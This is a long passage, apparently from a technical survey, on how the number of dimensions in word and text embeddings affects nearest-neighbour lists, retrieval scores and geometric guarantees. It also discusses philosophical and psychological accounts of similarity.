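Matryoshka training seems to be responsible for only a little of this robustness. Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2026), in *To MRL or not to MRL*, compared eight published encoders with and without it and found little difference in how quickly their scores fell. They then trained five pairs of encoders that differed only in Matryoshka training. The ordinary encoder in each pair matched or beat its partner at almost every length until about 80% of the coordinates were removed. Beyond that point, the Matryoshka encoder had a growing advantage. These encoders were fairly small and learned from a limited set of sentence pairs, so larger ones might benefit more from Matryoshka training.

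Comparisons between separately trained encoders are harder to interpret. In *Benchmarking Patent Embeddings*, Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026) tested 22 models on 113,148 patents. Three Qwen3 models, with vectors of 1,024, 2,560 and 3,584 dimensions, had nDCG@10 scores of 0.167, 0.187 and 0.187 for finding cited patents. The models with larger vectors also have many more parameters, so the gain from the smallest to the middle model doesn't show that the extra dimensions helped.

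### Why scores stay steady while neighbours change

The two sets of results are compatible, partly because the usual scores ignore most of a list of neighbours. Chesnokov and Mingazov's test has exactly one correct fragment for each question. In that case nDCG@10 is

1 / log₂(1 + rank of the correct fragment)

if the fragment is among the first ten, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the correct fragment is in first place, and after truncation it is still there but the other nine results are all different. The score is 1 in both cases, while the overlap is 0.1. If instead all ten results stay the same but the correct one slips from first to second place, the overlap is 1 and the score falls to 0.63.

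Some of the other nine results may also be relevant. In a check of 50 questions, Chesnokov and Mingazov found five with more than one relevant fragment in the top ten, mostly near duplicates or equivalent solutions, but the test does not count these extra fragments. The patent test of Yousefiramandi and Cooney has only slightly more relevant documents per query, since half of its queries have just one.

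Correlations between whole rankings are also a poor guide to the top ten. In their 2025 experiments, Takeshita and colleagues found that document rankings before and after halving the vectors had a rank correlation above 0.8 for every encoder. But the top ten can change a lot even at much higher correlations. Suppose a program ranks 1,000 documents, and shortening the vectors shuffles the top 30 at random but leaves the other 970 in place. The rank correlation between the two lists is about 0.99997, yet on average only 3.3 of the original top ten remain in the top ten.

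Classification depends even less on exact neighbours. A classifier that judges film reviews has to separate favourable sentences from unfavourable ones, so a sentence can swap all its neighbours for others of the same kind and still be classified the same way. In Loganathan and colleagues' tests, truncation changed such a classifier's answer in at most about 7% of cases for MiniLM and 2% for GTE-small, although MiniLM's lists of neighbours changed a great deal.

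The size of the cut explains some of the remaining contrast. Going from 200 dimensions to 32 removes 84% of a word vector's coordinates. Cuts of that size also hurt the scores of most encoders, and the reassuring results mainly come from removing half the dimensions or fewer. But moderate cuts disturb neighbours too. With MiniLM, sentences lost 28% of their nearest neighbours when a third of the dimensions were removed.

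In one experiment, Loganathan and colleagues measured changes in both nearest neighbours and retrieval quality on the same vectors. They used MiniLM to match 300 scientific claims with relevant abstracts in SciFact, a collection of 5,183 abstracts. At 128 of the 384 dimensions, 22% of the nearest abstracts had changed, and the retrieval score, nDCG@10, had fallen by 0.034. At 32 dimensions, 51% had changed, and the score had fallen by 0.192. The moderate cut mostly replaced abstracts that the test doesn't count as relevant, while the severe one also removed many relevant ones. The moderate cut could therefore be acceptable for finding the right abstract near the top of the list, but it changes about one in five of the abstracts identified as most similar to a claim.

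## What geometry guarantees and rules out

The overlap figures so far come from particular sets of vectors, and another corpus or training method could give different ones. Some limits follow from geometry alone and hold for any set of vectors. They depend on what must be preserved when the number of dimensions changes. A space with fewer dimensions can keep every distance between words roughly right and still put many close neighbours in the wrong order.

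### Keeping the distances

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a result from 1984, says that any n points can move into a space of k dimensions so that every squared distance between them changes by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With the constants from a 2003 proof by Dasgupta and Gupta, this is possible whenever

k ≥ 4 ln n / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

The method is random projection, which after rescaling leaves squared distances unchanged on average. At this k, the probability that a given pair falls outside the allowed range is at most 2/n². There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the probability that at least one fails is at most 1 − 1/n. Some projection must therefore work for all pairs, and a program can find one by repeatedly trying random ones.

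For a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the formula gives these sizes:

| largest change in a squared distance | dimensions |
|---|---|
| 5% | 35,800 |
| 10% | 9,300 |
| 20% | 2,500 |
| 50% | 520 |
| 77% | 300 |

The number of dimensions the lemma requires does not depend on the number in the original space, and it depends only a little on the size of the vocabulary. Doubling the vocabulary to 100,000 words adds only about 600 dimensions at 10% error. Precision has a much larger effect, since halving the error roughly quadruples the number of dimensions. At 300 dimensions, the lemma guarantees almost nothing useful, because one distance could shrink by half while another grows by a third.

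This guarantee is for the worst case. It covers all 1.25 billion pairs of words, including the pair whose distance changes most. For any one pair, a random projection to 300 dimensions typically changes the squared distance by about 8% (the standard deviation is √(2/k) for k dimensions). The guarantee also covers every possible arrangement of points, including those that spread evenly in thousands of directions. If the word vectors lay in a flat 200-dimensional part of the space, 200 dimensions would keep every distance exactly. Luisto (2025), in *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors*, notes that results like this lemma tend to give poor estimates below several thousand dimensions, and nearly all word vectors have fewer dimensions than that.

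### Keeping the order

Neighbour lists depend on the order of the distances, and a small error can reverse it. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine, so ranking words by distance is the same as ranking them by cosine. Suppose two words have cosines of 0.572 and 0.564 with a third. That gap is as large as the change Rettenmeier saw for *momentum* and *relativistic* between two runs. The squared distances are 0.856 and 0.872. An error of up to 10% in each could raise the first to 0.942 and lower the second to 0.785, reversing their order.

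The first word is certain to stay ranked above only those words whose squared distance is more than 1.1/0.9 times its own, which are the words with a cosine below 0.477. Any word with a cosine between 0.477 and 0.572 could move above it, and a large vocabulary may have dozens of those.

Guaranteeing the order of the original two words would require an error below 0.93%, for which the formula gives about a million dimensions, far more than the 49,999 that can hold 50,000 points with no error. *Dimension-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Contrastive Embeddings for Triplets, Terminals & Top-k Nearest Neighbors* (Chatziafratis and Indyk, 2023) makes the general point that the error has to shrink with the smallest gap between distances. With n points, that gap can be as small as about 1/n, and the lemma then gives no reduction in dimensions.

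Chatziafratis and Indyk studied order directly, using triplets, which are comparisons of the form "*spinach* is closer to *chard* than to *asphalt*". People answer such questions more consistently than they rate similarity on a scale, and a full set of triplets determines, for each word, the order of all the others by closeness. Chatziafratis and Indyk proved that keeping every triplet among n items takes n/2 dimensions in the worst case, because n items can have far more orderings than n points in a low-dimensional space can produce.

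Two relaxations make the problem easier. One allows nearly equal distances to swap order. In the 9,300-dimensional projection, two distances can swap only if the larger was less than about 11% greater than the smaller before projection.

The other limits the number of words whose rankings matter. If someone needs only the rankings around k chosen words, k dimensions are enough to keep the order of all the remaining words exactly, however large the vocabulary. This works because the chosen words can be placed very far out, each along its own axis. A word's distance to the first chosen word then depends almost entirely on its first coordinate, its distance to the second chosen word on its second coordinate, and so on, so each coordinate can record a rank. A study of 50 words could therefore get their complete rankings right in 50 dimensions, but the space would be useless for measuring the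 similarity of any two of the other words.

### When comparisons fall to chance

Keeping every triplet is a strict demand, and a smaller space may keep only some of them. *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch* (Arvanitakis, Chatziafratis and Luo, 2026) measures how many it can keep by accuracy, the share of given triplets that a space gets right. Placing the words at random on a line gets half of the comparisons right on average, so the baseline is 50%.

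One theorem shows that, for any D of at least 240 and any small ε, there are sets of triplets that some arrangement in D dimensions satisfies completely. No arrangement of the same items in cD dimensions or fewer gets more than 50% + ε of those triplets right, which is hardly better than guessing. The constant c is less than 1 and depends on ε.

The proof draws triplets at random and settles each with a coin toss, so that *spinach* is as likely to be closer to *asphalt* as to *chard*. It has two parts:

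- **Enough dimensions.** Each triplet states that one distance is smaller than another. The set is contradictory only if these statements form a loop, such as a < b < c < a. With few enough triplets, there is almost certainly no loop. Because the triplets are also spread thinly over the words, a construction from earlier work fits them all into D dimensions.
- **Too few dimensions.** An arrangement of n points in d dimensions has roughly dn adjustable numbers. If the coin tosses greatly outnumber them, no setting of the numbers can agree with many more than half of the tosses.

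The word "collapse" overstates the theorem. The threshold for d is proportional to ε²D, and the proof uses only about Dn/240 triplets. If the theorem's unspecified constants are around 1, then for D = 300 and an accuracy of 60% the threshold is about a hundredth of a dimension, so the theorem rules out no value of d. It also requires D to be small compared with the square root of the number of words, so D = 300 needs a vocabulary well above 90,000.

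The experiments are more informative about ordinary sizes. Arvanitakis and colleagues placed 1,000 points at random on a sphere in 128 to 1,024 dimensions, drew a million triplets from the true distances, and fitted new points in fewer dimensions. They report that the results match a simpler rule, in which the share of triplets ordered correctly exceeds 50% by about √(d/D), where D is the original number of dimensions and d the reduced number. With 5% of the original dimensions, accuracy is then about 72%. For a cut from 300 dimensions to 100, the rule gives more than 100%, so it sets no limit.

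Random triplets are also a poor model of language. If *spinach* is closer to *chard* than to *asphalt*, the same is probably true of *kale*, but in random triplets each comparison is independent of the others. Points spread evenly over a sphere also differ from word vectors, in which a few directions account for much of the variation. Even in Loganathan and colleagues' most severe cuts in dimension, words kept far more of their neighbours than expected by chance. Arvanitakis and colleagues leave open whether structure such as clear gaps between distances would avoid the collapse. For word vectors, their result is better read as a warning that no general guarantee exists than as a prediction that the collapse will occur.

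They also proved that no efficient procedure can guarantee more than about 50% accuracy on every set of triplets, even when an arrangement on a line would satisfy nearly all of them. The proof relies on the Unique Games Conjecture, a standard assumption about which problems are hard. This limit, too, concerns the hardest possible sets, which may never arise in training on real text.

### Any ten words in twenty dimensions

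Other results seem much more encouraging. In *R²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) show that a search system needs at most 2k dimensions with inner products, or 2k + 1 with cosines, for every possible set of k items to be the top k results of some query. These limits hold for any number of items, so with cosines, 21 dimensions would be enough to return any ten words from a vocabulary of any size.

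The construction places the items along a curve. In four dimensions, item t has the coordinates (t, t², t³, t⁴). To retrieve items 2 and 4 out of five, the query must give them higher scores than the other three. The expression −(t − 2)²(t − 4)² does this, because it is zero for items 2 and 4 and negative for all others. Multiplied out, it is a weighted sum of t, t², t³ and t⁴ plus a constant, and the weights form the query vector (96, −52, 12, −1). The scores of the five items are 55, 64, 63, 64 and 55. Retrieving a set of k items this way requires powers up to 2k, and therefore 2k dimensions.

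*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction* (2025) describes the older principle behind this. If the items are arranged in a line and each query's answers switch between "wanted" and "not wanted" at most κ times along it, κ + 1 dimensions are enough to reproduce all the answers. Picking out k items takes at most 2k switches, however long the line is.

In the example, item 3 lost by one point. If 50,000 items are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, the margin for such a pair is (1/50,000)⁴, or 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹. A 64-bit number has only about 16 significant digits, so a computer would usually get the order wrong. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that limited precision may keep anyone from observing their bound.

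A bound that requires a margin gives a different picture. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, require all vectors to have length 1 and every wanted item to score at least 2γ above every unwanted one. They prove that d dimensions can then deliver every set of k out of n items only if

number of possible sets ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

The queries for two different sets must be at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around the queries do not overlap, and all of them must fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. The minimum number of dimensions therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of items. For sets of ten out of 50,000 words, the minimum is 39 dimensions with a gap of 0.2 between scores and 18 with a gap of 0.01. The minimum becomes restrictive only for long lists. With a gap of 0.2, returning any 1,000 out of a million items takes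 at least 3,296 dimensions.

The two results are compatible, since one allows arbitrarily small margins and the other does not. They differ more on what happens in practice. Weller and colleagues adjusted item and query vectors directly by gradient descent until every pair of items was retrievable, and increased the number of items until this failed. For 100 items they needed more than 18 dimensions, although their bound requires only 4. They fitted a cubic curve to the largest number of items that worked for each number of dimensions, and it gives about 106,000 items at 300 dimensions.

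Wang and colleagues repeated the test for pairs, but set each query to the average of the items it should retrieve. They easily fitted more items than the cubic curve allows, and the number seemed to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Weller and colleagues' procedure could also have used these average vectors, so the best possible result with free queries cannot be worse. The cubic curve must therefore reflect how well the optimisation worked, and it is weak evidence of how many items the space can hold.

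### When the queries are the words themselves

Both results let the builder choose a separate query vector for every set of answers. In a neighbour list, however, the query is the word's own vector, so moving it also changes the word's place on other words' lists. The 2k bound does not hold under this restriction.

A list of one neighbour shows why. With k = 1, the bound for cosines is three dimensions, where vectors of length 1 are points on a globe. On a globe, as in a plane, one point can be the nearest neighbour of at most five others. If there were six, two of them would be within 60 degrees of each other as seen from the centre point, and one of those two would be closer to the other than to the centre point. In a space with more dimensions, a word can be the nearest neighbour of ten others. If the word is at the origin and the ten others are one unit out along separate axes, each is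 1 away from the word and 1.41 away from the rest. No arrangement on the globe can make one word the nearest neighbour of all ten.

*Embedding Dimension of Contrastive Learning and k-Nearest Neighbors* (Avdiukhin, Chatziafratis and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where each item also serves as a query. It first requires only that each word's k original nearest neighbours stay in the right order relative to each other. The construction adds words one at a time, solving a small set of equations for each so that the new word's inner products with its neighbours already in place have the right ranks. Extra coordinates then make all the vectors equally long. This takes at most 4(k + 1) dimensions, or 44 for ten neighbours, whatever the size of the vocabulary.

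However, other words can still become nearer than those ten. Avdiukhin and colleagues proved that a number of dimensions proportional to k¹⁰ times a power of log n is enough to keep a word's k nearest neighbours the same among n words, and later improved k¹⁰ to k³. For ten neighbours, k³ is already 1,000 before the logarithms and constants. This is an upper limit on the number needed, so fewer dimensions may be enough.

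So geometry doesn't rule out a 300-dimensional space with the right ten neighbours for every word, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists for a given vocabulary. All these constructions also start from the correct neighbour lists. SVD and skip-gram fit co-occurrence counts without trying to preserve each word's ten nearest neighbours, so their overlap can be far lower than the best a space of that size could achieve.

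### If text comes from a fixed number of topics

A guarantee about similarity itself is possible if the text has a simple enough structure. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* assumes that a corpus contains K topics, each with its own word probabilities, and that every document mixes these topics in its own proportions and draws its words independently from the mixture. For each pair of words, the relevant table contains the ratio of their actual to their chance co-occurrence, minus 1. For *spinach* and *garlic* in the invented counts, this would be 1.875 − 1 = 0.875.

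Under these assumptions the table has rank exactly K − 1, because each cell depends only on how the topic proportions vary between documents, and K proportions that add up to 1 can vary in only K − 1 ways. Any vectors whose inner products equal this table have the same distances between words, whether the vectors have K − 1 dimensions or a thousand. A suitable rotation makes all the extra coordinates zero. Two words that occur in the same proportions across topics have identical vectors, even if one is much rarer.

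This is the only result here under which the number of dimensions stops mattering once it is large enough, and using it doesn't require knowing K. But it describes exact probabilities, and a real table contains sampling error, which makes the extra coordinates nonzero. It also ignores word order and grammar, so it preserves only similarity of topic, by which *coffee* and *cup* could be nearly identical.

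Skip-gram fits the logarithm of the ratio, and taking logarithms generally destroys the low rank. The paper proves that vectors that reproduced this target exactly would preserve distances up to a limited distortion, but trained vectors only approximate it. In simulated corpora with K = 2 to 50 topics, the leading K − 1 directions accounted for 91 to 99% of the target's total strength, measured by the sizes of its eigenvalues. The share falls when each document concentrates on a few topics, as many real documents do.

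The economist Simon Freyaldenhoven, who wrote the paper, ran the test on real text using descriptions of 363 American metropolitan areas. He averaged the word vectors in each description, sorted the areas into five groups, and measured how much the employment response to shocks differed between groups. With SVD and skip-gram vectors, this difference stayed about the same from 10 to 200 dimensions. With CBOW vectors, which the theory does not cover, it changed by up to a factor of two. Freyaldenhoven attributes this change to the grouping procedure, which kept switching between two nearly equally good ways of dividing the areas.

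The flat results agree with the theory but are a weak test of it. Sorting 363 texts into five groups uses only broad differences, which a few strong directions can capture, and averaging about 500 words smooths out changes in individual vectors. Neighbour lists are more sensitive to such changes, and Pierrejean and Tanguy's lists changed considerably between 100 and 600 dimensions. Either ordinary text has more than 100 topics in this sense, or the extra dimensions mostly fit noise.

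### Why everything can end up equally far away

High-dimensional spaces produce many near ties in distance, an effect called distance concentration, and these ties make neighbour lists fragile. The distance between two random points adds up contributions from many directions, and the more directions there are, the more the large and small contributions average out. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d.

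If 50,000 words had vectors in completely random directions, a word's nearest neighbours would have roughly these cosines:

| dimensions | nearest word | tenth nearest |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 300 | 0.23 | 0.20 |

In 300 dimensions, the gap between the first and tenth neighbours is about 0.03, and all ten are hardly closer than the rest of the vocabulary. In 25 dimensions, that gap is more than twice as large, and the neighbours stand out clearly.

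Concentration depends on the intrinsic dimension, which is the number of dimensions the points fill, rather than on the number of coordinates in each vector. In Rettenmeier's 300-dimensional space, words and their neighbours had cosines of around 0.57 to 0.68, which random directions would reach only in about 25 to 40 dimensions. This comparison doesn't measure the intrinsic dimension, because related words cluster, but it does show that 300-dimensional word vectors are much less concentrated than their number of coordinates suggests.

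Token vectors from language models also differ from random directions. Luisto computed the cosines between all pairs of input token vectors in several models. For a version of BERT with 768 dimensions, they averaged 0.44 with a standard deviation of 0.098. Random directions would average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.036. The spread is about what random directions would have in 100 dimensions, and the high average means that nearly all the vectors point partly in a common direction.

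When word vectors share a common direction, some words can become hubs, which appear on very many neighbour lists. Suppose that every vector has a cosine of 0.5 with the common direction and otherwise points at random, except for one word whose cosine is 0.6. That word tends to be slightly closer to every other word. If each list holds a word's ten nearest neighbours, the average word is on ten lists. The exceptional word is on about 17 if the random part fills 25 dimensions, and about 260 if it fills 300. In 300 dimensions, the other words' cosines are so close together that its small advantage puts it ahead of most of them.

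Hubs cannot form in very small spaces. In a plane, a word can be among the ten nearest neighbours of at most 60 others, by the same argument about angles that shows it can be the single nearest neighbour of at most five. A word that is on 260 lists in a large space must therefore disappear from at least 200 of them when the space shrinks to a plane. Some of those losses may be improvements, since a hub can be on a list more because of the common direction than because its meaning is similar.

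A remedy for one of the two problems can worsen the other. Subtracting the average vector, as Mu and Viswanath do, removes the common lean and the hubs it causes. Lowering the weighting exponent α also weakens the leading directions, but it spreads the vectors over more dimensions, so their cosines become more concentrated.

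## Whether closeness in a single space is a principled judgement

Two words can be close in a space of N dimensions and far apart in one of N + 1. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024) ask in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning* whether such a pair is similar in meaning. Their question comes from an objection by the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, who argued that a claim about closeness depends on the dimensions of the space, so whoever makes it has to justify the dimensions first.

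Adding a dimension can move two close words far apart. Two words with coordinates (0.1, 3) and (0.1, −3) have a cosine of 1 if only the first coordinate counts and −0.998 if both do. A single extra dimension has this effect only if it accounts for most of the length of both words' vectors, which is rare. But going from 100 dimensions to 300 adds 200, and changes of that size replace many close neighbours.

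People defend a particular number of dimensions as the true one, the best for some purpose, or the best at filtering out noise. A fourth view is that no number helps until someone states in what respect the words are supposed to be similar.

### The number behind the language

Landauer and Dumais argue that there is a true number of dimensions by imagining a sender and a receiver. The sender stores words as points in a space with many dimensions and tends to choose words that are near each other. The receiver sees only the text and estimates the distances between words from how often they occur together. These estimates should improve, especially for words that rarely or never occur together, if the receiver fits them into a space with the same number of dimensions as the sender's, or nearly the same. A mind could find the right number by trial and error, through evolution or learning, because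 the model predicts which words should occur in the same contexts.

If this is right, whether two words are close is a fact about their distance in the sender's space. Landauer and Dumais's evidence is the peak in TOEFL scores at around 300 dimensions, but noise alone can produce a peak. Suppose the true table has thousands of directions that get steadily weaker, with no cut-off. Scores would still peak where the next direction contains more noise than signal, and the peak would move to a higher number of dimensions as the corpus grew, as Bullinaria and Levy's peaks did.

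Even if there were one true number of dimensions, the best number could change with the amount of text, because with too little text it would be lower than the true one. Better evidence for a true number would be scores on different tests and corpora that all stop improving at the same number of dimensions. Instead, the best number differs between tests even on the same corpus. The peak in TOEFL scores is also too broad to single out 300.

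The sender should often use near-synonyms together, because they are almost at the same point in the space. But people usually use only one of *overweight* and *corpulent* in a given utterance, as Landauer and Dumais themselves point out. A real corpus also has thousands of authors, whose spaces need not all have the same number of dimensions. Landauer and Dumais thought it too early to tell whether their model was a mathematical convenience or the actual mechanism.

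### The number for a purpose

According to Grindrod and colleagues, builders in practice choose the number of dimensions by looking at the task, the state of the art and scores on evaluation tests. They see this as setting a parameter by experiment, not as an objection to word spaces. The best argument for this view is that different tasks favour different numbers of dimensions, as Melamud and colleagues found with analysing grammar and judging whether sentences were favourable. If words are only ever similar for a particular task, two spaces can place the same pair of words at different distances without contradicting each other.

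A purpose can also narrow what "similar" means. *A Reflective View on Text Similarity* divides text similarity into structure, style and content, and sorts applications by these three. Someone checking whether two anonymous letters have the same author cares about style, while someone removing duplicate news stories cares about content.

A good test score is evidence that a space is reliable on average, but not that it places any particular pair of words correctly. Pierrejean and Tanguy's 100- and 600-dimensional models had nearly the same test scores but quite different neighbours. Both sizes suited the purpose equally well, so we can't use the purpose to choose between their neighbours.

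A linguist may have no further task in mind and only want to know whether two words are close in meaning, and testing a space on that would require knowing the answer in advance. Choosing the number of dimensions that works best for a task is well justified for a search engine, where the quality of the results is what matters. The same choice is harder to justify as a basis for saying how close *spinach* and *chard* are, unless the test contains plenty of words like them.

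### The number that filters noise

With Yin and Shen's oracle space, a builder can justify the number of dimensions without human tests or a theory of the mind, and can also get that number wrong. Its weakness is that each way of weighting the counts has its own oracle, and so its own best number.

Even the right number for a given table leaves the cosines open, because of the freedom to rescale that Steck and colleagues studied. Suppose a two-dimensional model has these invented vectors:

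| | vector | | vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| spinach | (1, 1) | garlic | (2, 1) |
| chard | (1, −1) | leaves | (2, −1) |

The inner products are 3 for *spinach* with *garlic* and for *chard* with *leaves*, and 1 for the other two pairs. The model's predictions depend only on these products. If we multiply the first coordinate of both words by 3 and divide the first coordinate of both contexts by 3, *spinach* becomes (3, 1) and *garlic* becomes (2/3, 1), and their product is still 3. The other products don't change either, but the cosine of *spinach* and *chard* goes from 0 to 0.8. If we do the same to the second coordinate instead, the cosine becomes −0.8.

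In general, if W is the table of word vectors and C the table of context vectors, then

WCᵀ = (WD)(D⁻¹Cᵀ)

for any table D that has nonzero numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Whether training settles D depends on the regularisation, a penalty on large values that keeps a model from fitting noise. If the penalty applies to the products WCᵀ, D has no effect on it, and the cosines between words are arbitrary. Steck and colleagues note that this kind of penalty has given better predictions on held-out data than the alternative, so good predictions are no sign of meaningful cosines.

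The alternative, which penalises the two sets of vectors separately, makes the cosines unique because stretching one set has a cost. A direction of strength σ is scaled by √(σ − λ) in both sets, where λ is the size of the penalty, and it disappears if σ is less than λ. The two directions in the example have strengths of 4 and 2, so the cosine of *spinach* and *chard* is 1/(3 − λ) until the weaker direction disappears at λ = 2:

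| penalty λ | near 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cosine | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1 |

The builder still has to choose λ, usually to get good predictions. A larger penalty also removes more directions, so in this model choosing λ is partly choosing the number of dimensions.

Steck and colleagues suggest two remedies. The first is to train on the cosine itself. A later proof supports this, but it doesn't cover skip-gram or SVD vectors. The second is to compare words by their rows in the table of predicted products. *Spinach* has the row (3, 1) and *chard* has (1, 3), so their cosine is 0.6 whatever D is.

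For SVD vectors, comparing predicted rows is the same as using a weighting exponent of 1. This makes the cosines unique, but Bullinaria and Levy, and Levy and Goldberg, got better similarities with lower exponents. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) proposes a simple check of whether cosine is reliable for a given encoder.

The cosines of ordinary skip-gram vectors are far from random, so "arbitrary" is too strong a word for them. Training treats words and contexts alike, which keeps the two sets of vectors roughly in balance. But the cosines come from the training procedure, and the objective does not require them. Steck and colleagues' proofs cover only linear models. They expect, but do not prove, that deep networks have the same problem or a worse one.

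### Similar in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman (1972) argued more generally, in *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, that similarity can't be measured by counting shared properties, because any two things share equally many. Suppose *spinach*, *chard* and *asphalt* are the only things in the world, and treat membership of any group of them as a property. *Spinach* and *chard* share two properties, because both are in the group of those two and in the group of all three. *Spinach* and *asphalt* also share two. With n things, every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² properties.

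Some properties must therefore count for more than others, and Goodman thought their importance varies with context and interest. At an airport check-in, which bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them. A spectator may notice their shape and colour, the pilot cares about their weight, and the passengers care about who owns them and where they are going.

A cosine between word vectors is a weighted count of shared properties, where the properties are contexts and the weights come from PMI, the exponent and the number of dimensions. Cutting a space from 300 dimensions to 100 gives 200 directions a weight of zero. Goodman thought that calling things similar without choosing which properties count, and how much, is like calling something moving without a frame of reference. He thought "similar" had a further problem, because the word becomes unnecessary once we say in what respect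 things are similar. For example, instead of saying that two bags are similar in weight, we can say that they weigh about the same.

A defender of word spaces can reply that closeness in them is similarity in a specified respect, namely the contexts where the words occur, in a given corpus and with given weights. This claim is definite and much narrower than "similar in meaning". Goodman also left room for measures of this kind. He accepted closeness on a map of colours or tones as a standard measure under laboratory conditions, if many laboratory methods for comparing them give closely matching maps. But he added that the results "create rather than reflect a measure of sensory similarity".

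### Judgements that no space can match

Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, argued that human judgements of similarity break the rules of distance. The distance from A to B is the same as from B to A, but people tend to say that North Korea is like China, not that China is like North Korea. Tversky gave 69 Israeli students 21 pairs of countries and asked which way round they would compare them. Most students put the more prominent country second in every pair, and 66 of the 69 preferred to say that North Korea is like China. Two other groups of 77 people each rated the similarity of the same pairs on a 20-point scale, with the order of the countries in each pair reversed between the groups. The average rating was significantly higher when the more prominent country came second.

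Tversky's contrast model explains this with sets of features:

similarity of a to b = θ × (shared features) − u × (features of a only) − v × (features of b only)

If people focus on the first item, u is larger than v. Suppose a student knows 5 features of North Korea and 12 of China, the two countries share 4 of these features, and θ = 1, u = 0.5 and v = 0.1. The similarity of North Korea to China is then 4 − 0.5 − 0.8 = 2.7, and the similarity of China to North Korea is 4 − 4 − 0.1 = −0.1.

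The cosine between two words is the same in both directions, however many dimensions the space has. Cosines also can't fit an example that Tversky adapted from William James. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are near each other, and Cuba was similar to Russia in its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. If the first two pairs each have a cosine of 0.9, the third must have a cosine of at least 0.62 in any number of dimensions, because the angle between Jamaica and Russia can't exceed the sum of the other two angles.

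The objection is less damaging to neighbour lists, which can be asymmetric too. *Tiger* can be first on the list for *leopard* while *leopard* is far down the list for *tiger*, and Tversky notes that people also think of *tiger* in response to *leopard* more often than the reverse. The asymmetries can also be modest. In an experiment with briefly shown letters, people mistook one letter for another in 17.1% of trials when the comparison letter was part of the standard, as F is part of E, and in 12.4% when the standard was part of the comparison letter. Tversky concluded that symmetry is a useful approximation in many contexts but not a universal principle.

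Tversky also reported that the similarity of two items depends on which other items are present, but this finding has held up less well. People chose which of three faces was most like a neutral one, and they chose a frowning face more often when the other two were both smiling. Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, repeated this and a version with countries and found an average effect of 4.75%. However, people who think a smile is closer to neutral have to divide their choices between the two smiling faces, which also makes the frowning face more likely to be chosen most often. When participants ranked all the options instead, to avoid this problem, no effect remained. The finding is therefore weak evidence against a fixed space, where the cosine of two words is the same whichever other words someone is considering, but the asymmetries don't depend on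 it.

### Comparing words along one direction

A cosine adds up the overlap on each dimension, and LSA gives every dimension the same fixed weight. In a footnote, Landauer and Dumais call it a short step to let the weights vary with attention, motivation or context. They note that this would bring LSA close to Tversky's account and allow asymmetric judgements, for example if the first word in a comparison determined the weights.

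Choosing weights sensibly requires knowing what the dimensions stand for. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024), in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, use independent component analysis, a method that finds axes people can often interpret. Each word has large values on only a few axes, so the cosine becomes a sum of a few shared meanings. A statistical test picks out the axes that matter, which shows the respects in which two words are similar. But the method normally starts by giving all directions equal variance, so its cosines can differ from those of the original vectors.

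Another option is to choose the respect in which words are compared before measuring how close they are. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic projection*, point out that dolphins and alligators are similar in size but not in how dangerous they are, while a word space gives the pair a single cosine. To compare animals by size, they subtract the vector of *small* from that of *large* and take the inner product of each animal's vector with the result. Two animals count as similar in size if their inner products are close.

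A scale based on one pair of opposites would be unreliable, so Grand and colleagues used three words for each end, such as *large*, *big* and *huge* against *small*, *little* and *tiny*, and averaged the nine differences. The nine differences for a feature pointed in only roughly the same direction. On average, each had a cosine of 0.533 with the mean of the other eight, compared with 0.095 with the mean for a different feature.

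The test used 300-dimensional GloVe vectors and covered 52 combinations of a category and a feature, such as animals by size or sports by danger. About 25 people rated the items in each combination on a scale from 0 to 100. The published version, *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features* (2022), reports that semantic projection recovers human judgements across various categories and properties.

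This answers Goodman in the way he expected, by replacing "similar" with "about the same size". It also makes the number of dimensions easier to judge, because a builder can use the ratings to check whether a space with a given number of dimensions still distinguishes large things from small ones, without having to decide how many dimensions similarity has.

### Human judgements as an outside standard

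If people's own judgements had a fixed number of dimensions, that number could serve as a standard for word spaces. Osgood's ratings of words gave three, but those dimensions describe emotional associations, so two quite different misfortunes, perhaps *flood* and *burglary*, could have nearly the same values. Landauer and Dumais's two- and three-dimensional spaces did little better than guessing when identifying synonyms, so three dimensions are far too few for that task.

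Judgements of objects give a much larger number of dimensions. In 2020, the psychologist Martin Hebart and colleagues reported on about 1.5 million choices in which people looked at pictures of three objects, from a set of 1,854, and picked the odd one out. A program gave each object a list of non-negative coordinates and adjusted them to predict the choices. A penalty on large coordinates pushed unneeded dimensions to zero, and 49 remained. Most were easy to name, such as being an animal or being made of metal.

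With about 4.7 million choices, the same approach later gave 66 dimensions. The number therefore depends on the amount of data, as it does for word vectors, and also on the size of the penalty. In 2025, Changde Du and colleagues had a language model and a model that also takes images make millions of such choices about the same objects, and described the results with 66 dimensions too. The objects, task and method of analysis were much the same, so this isn't separate evidence that human meaning has 66 dimensions. All the objects can also be photographed, so the result doesn't cover words like *justice* or *although*.

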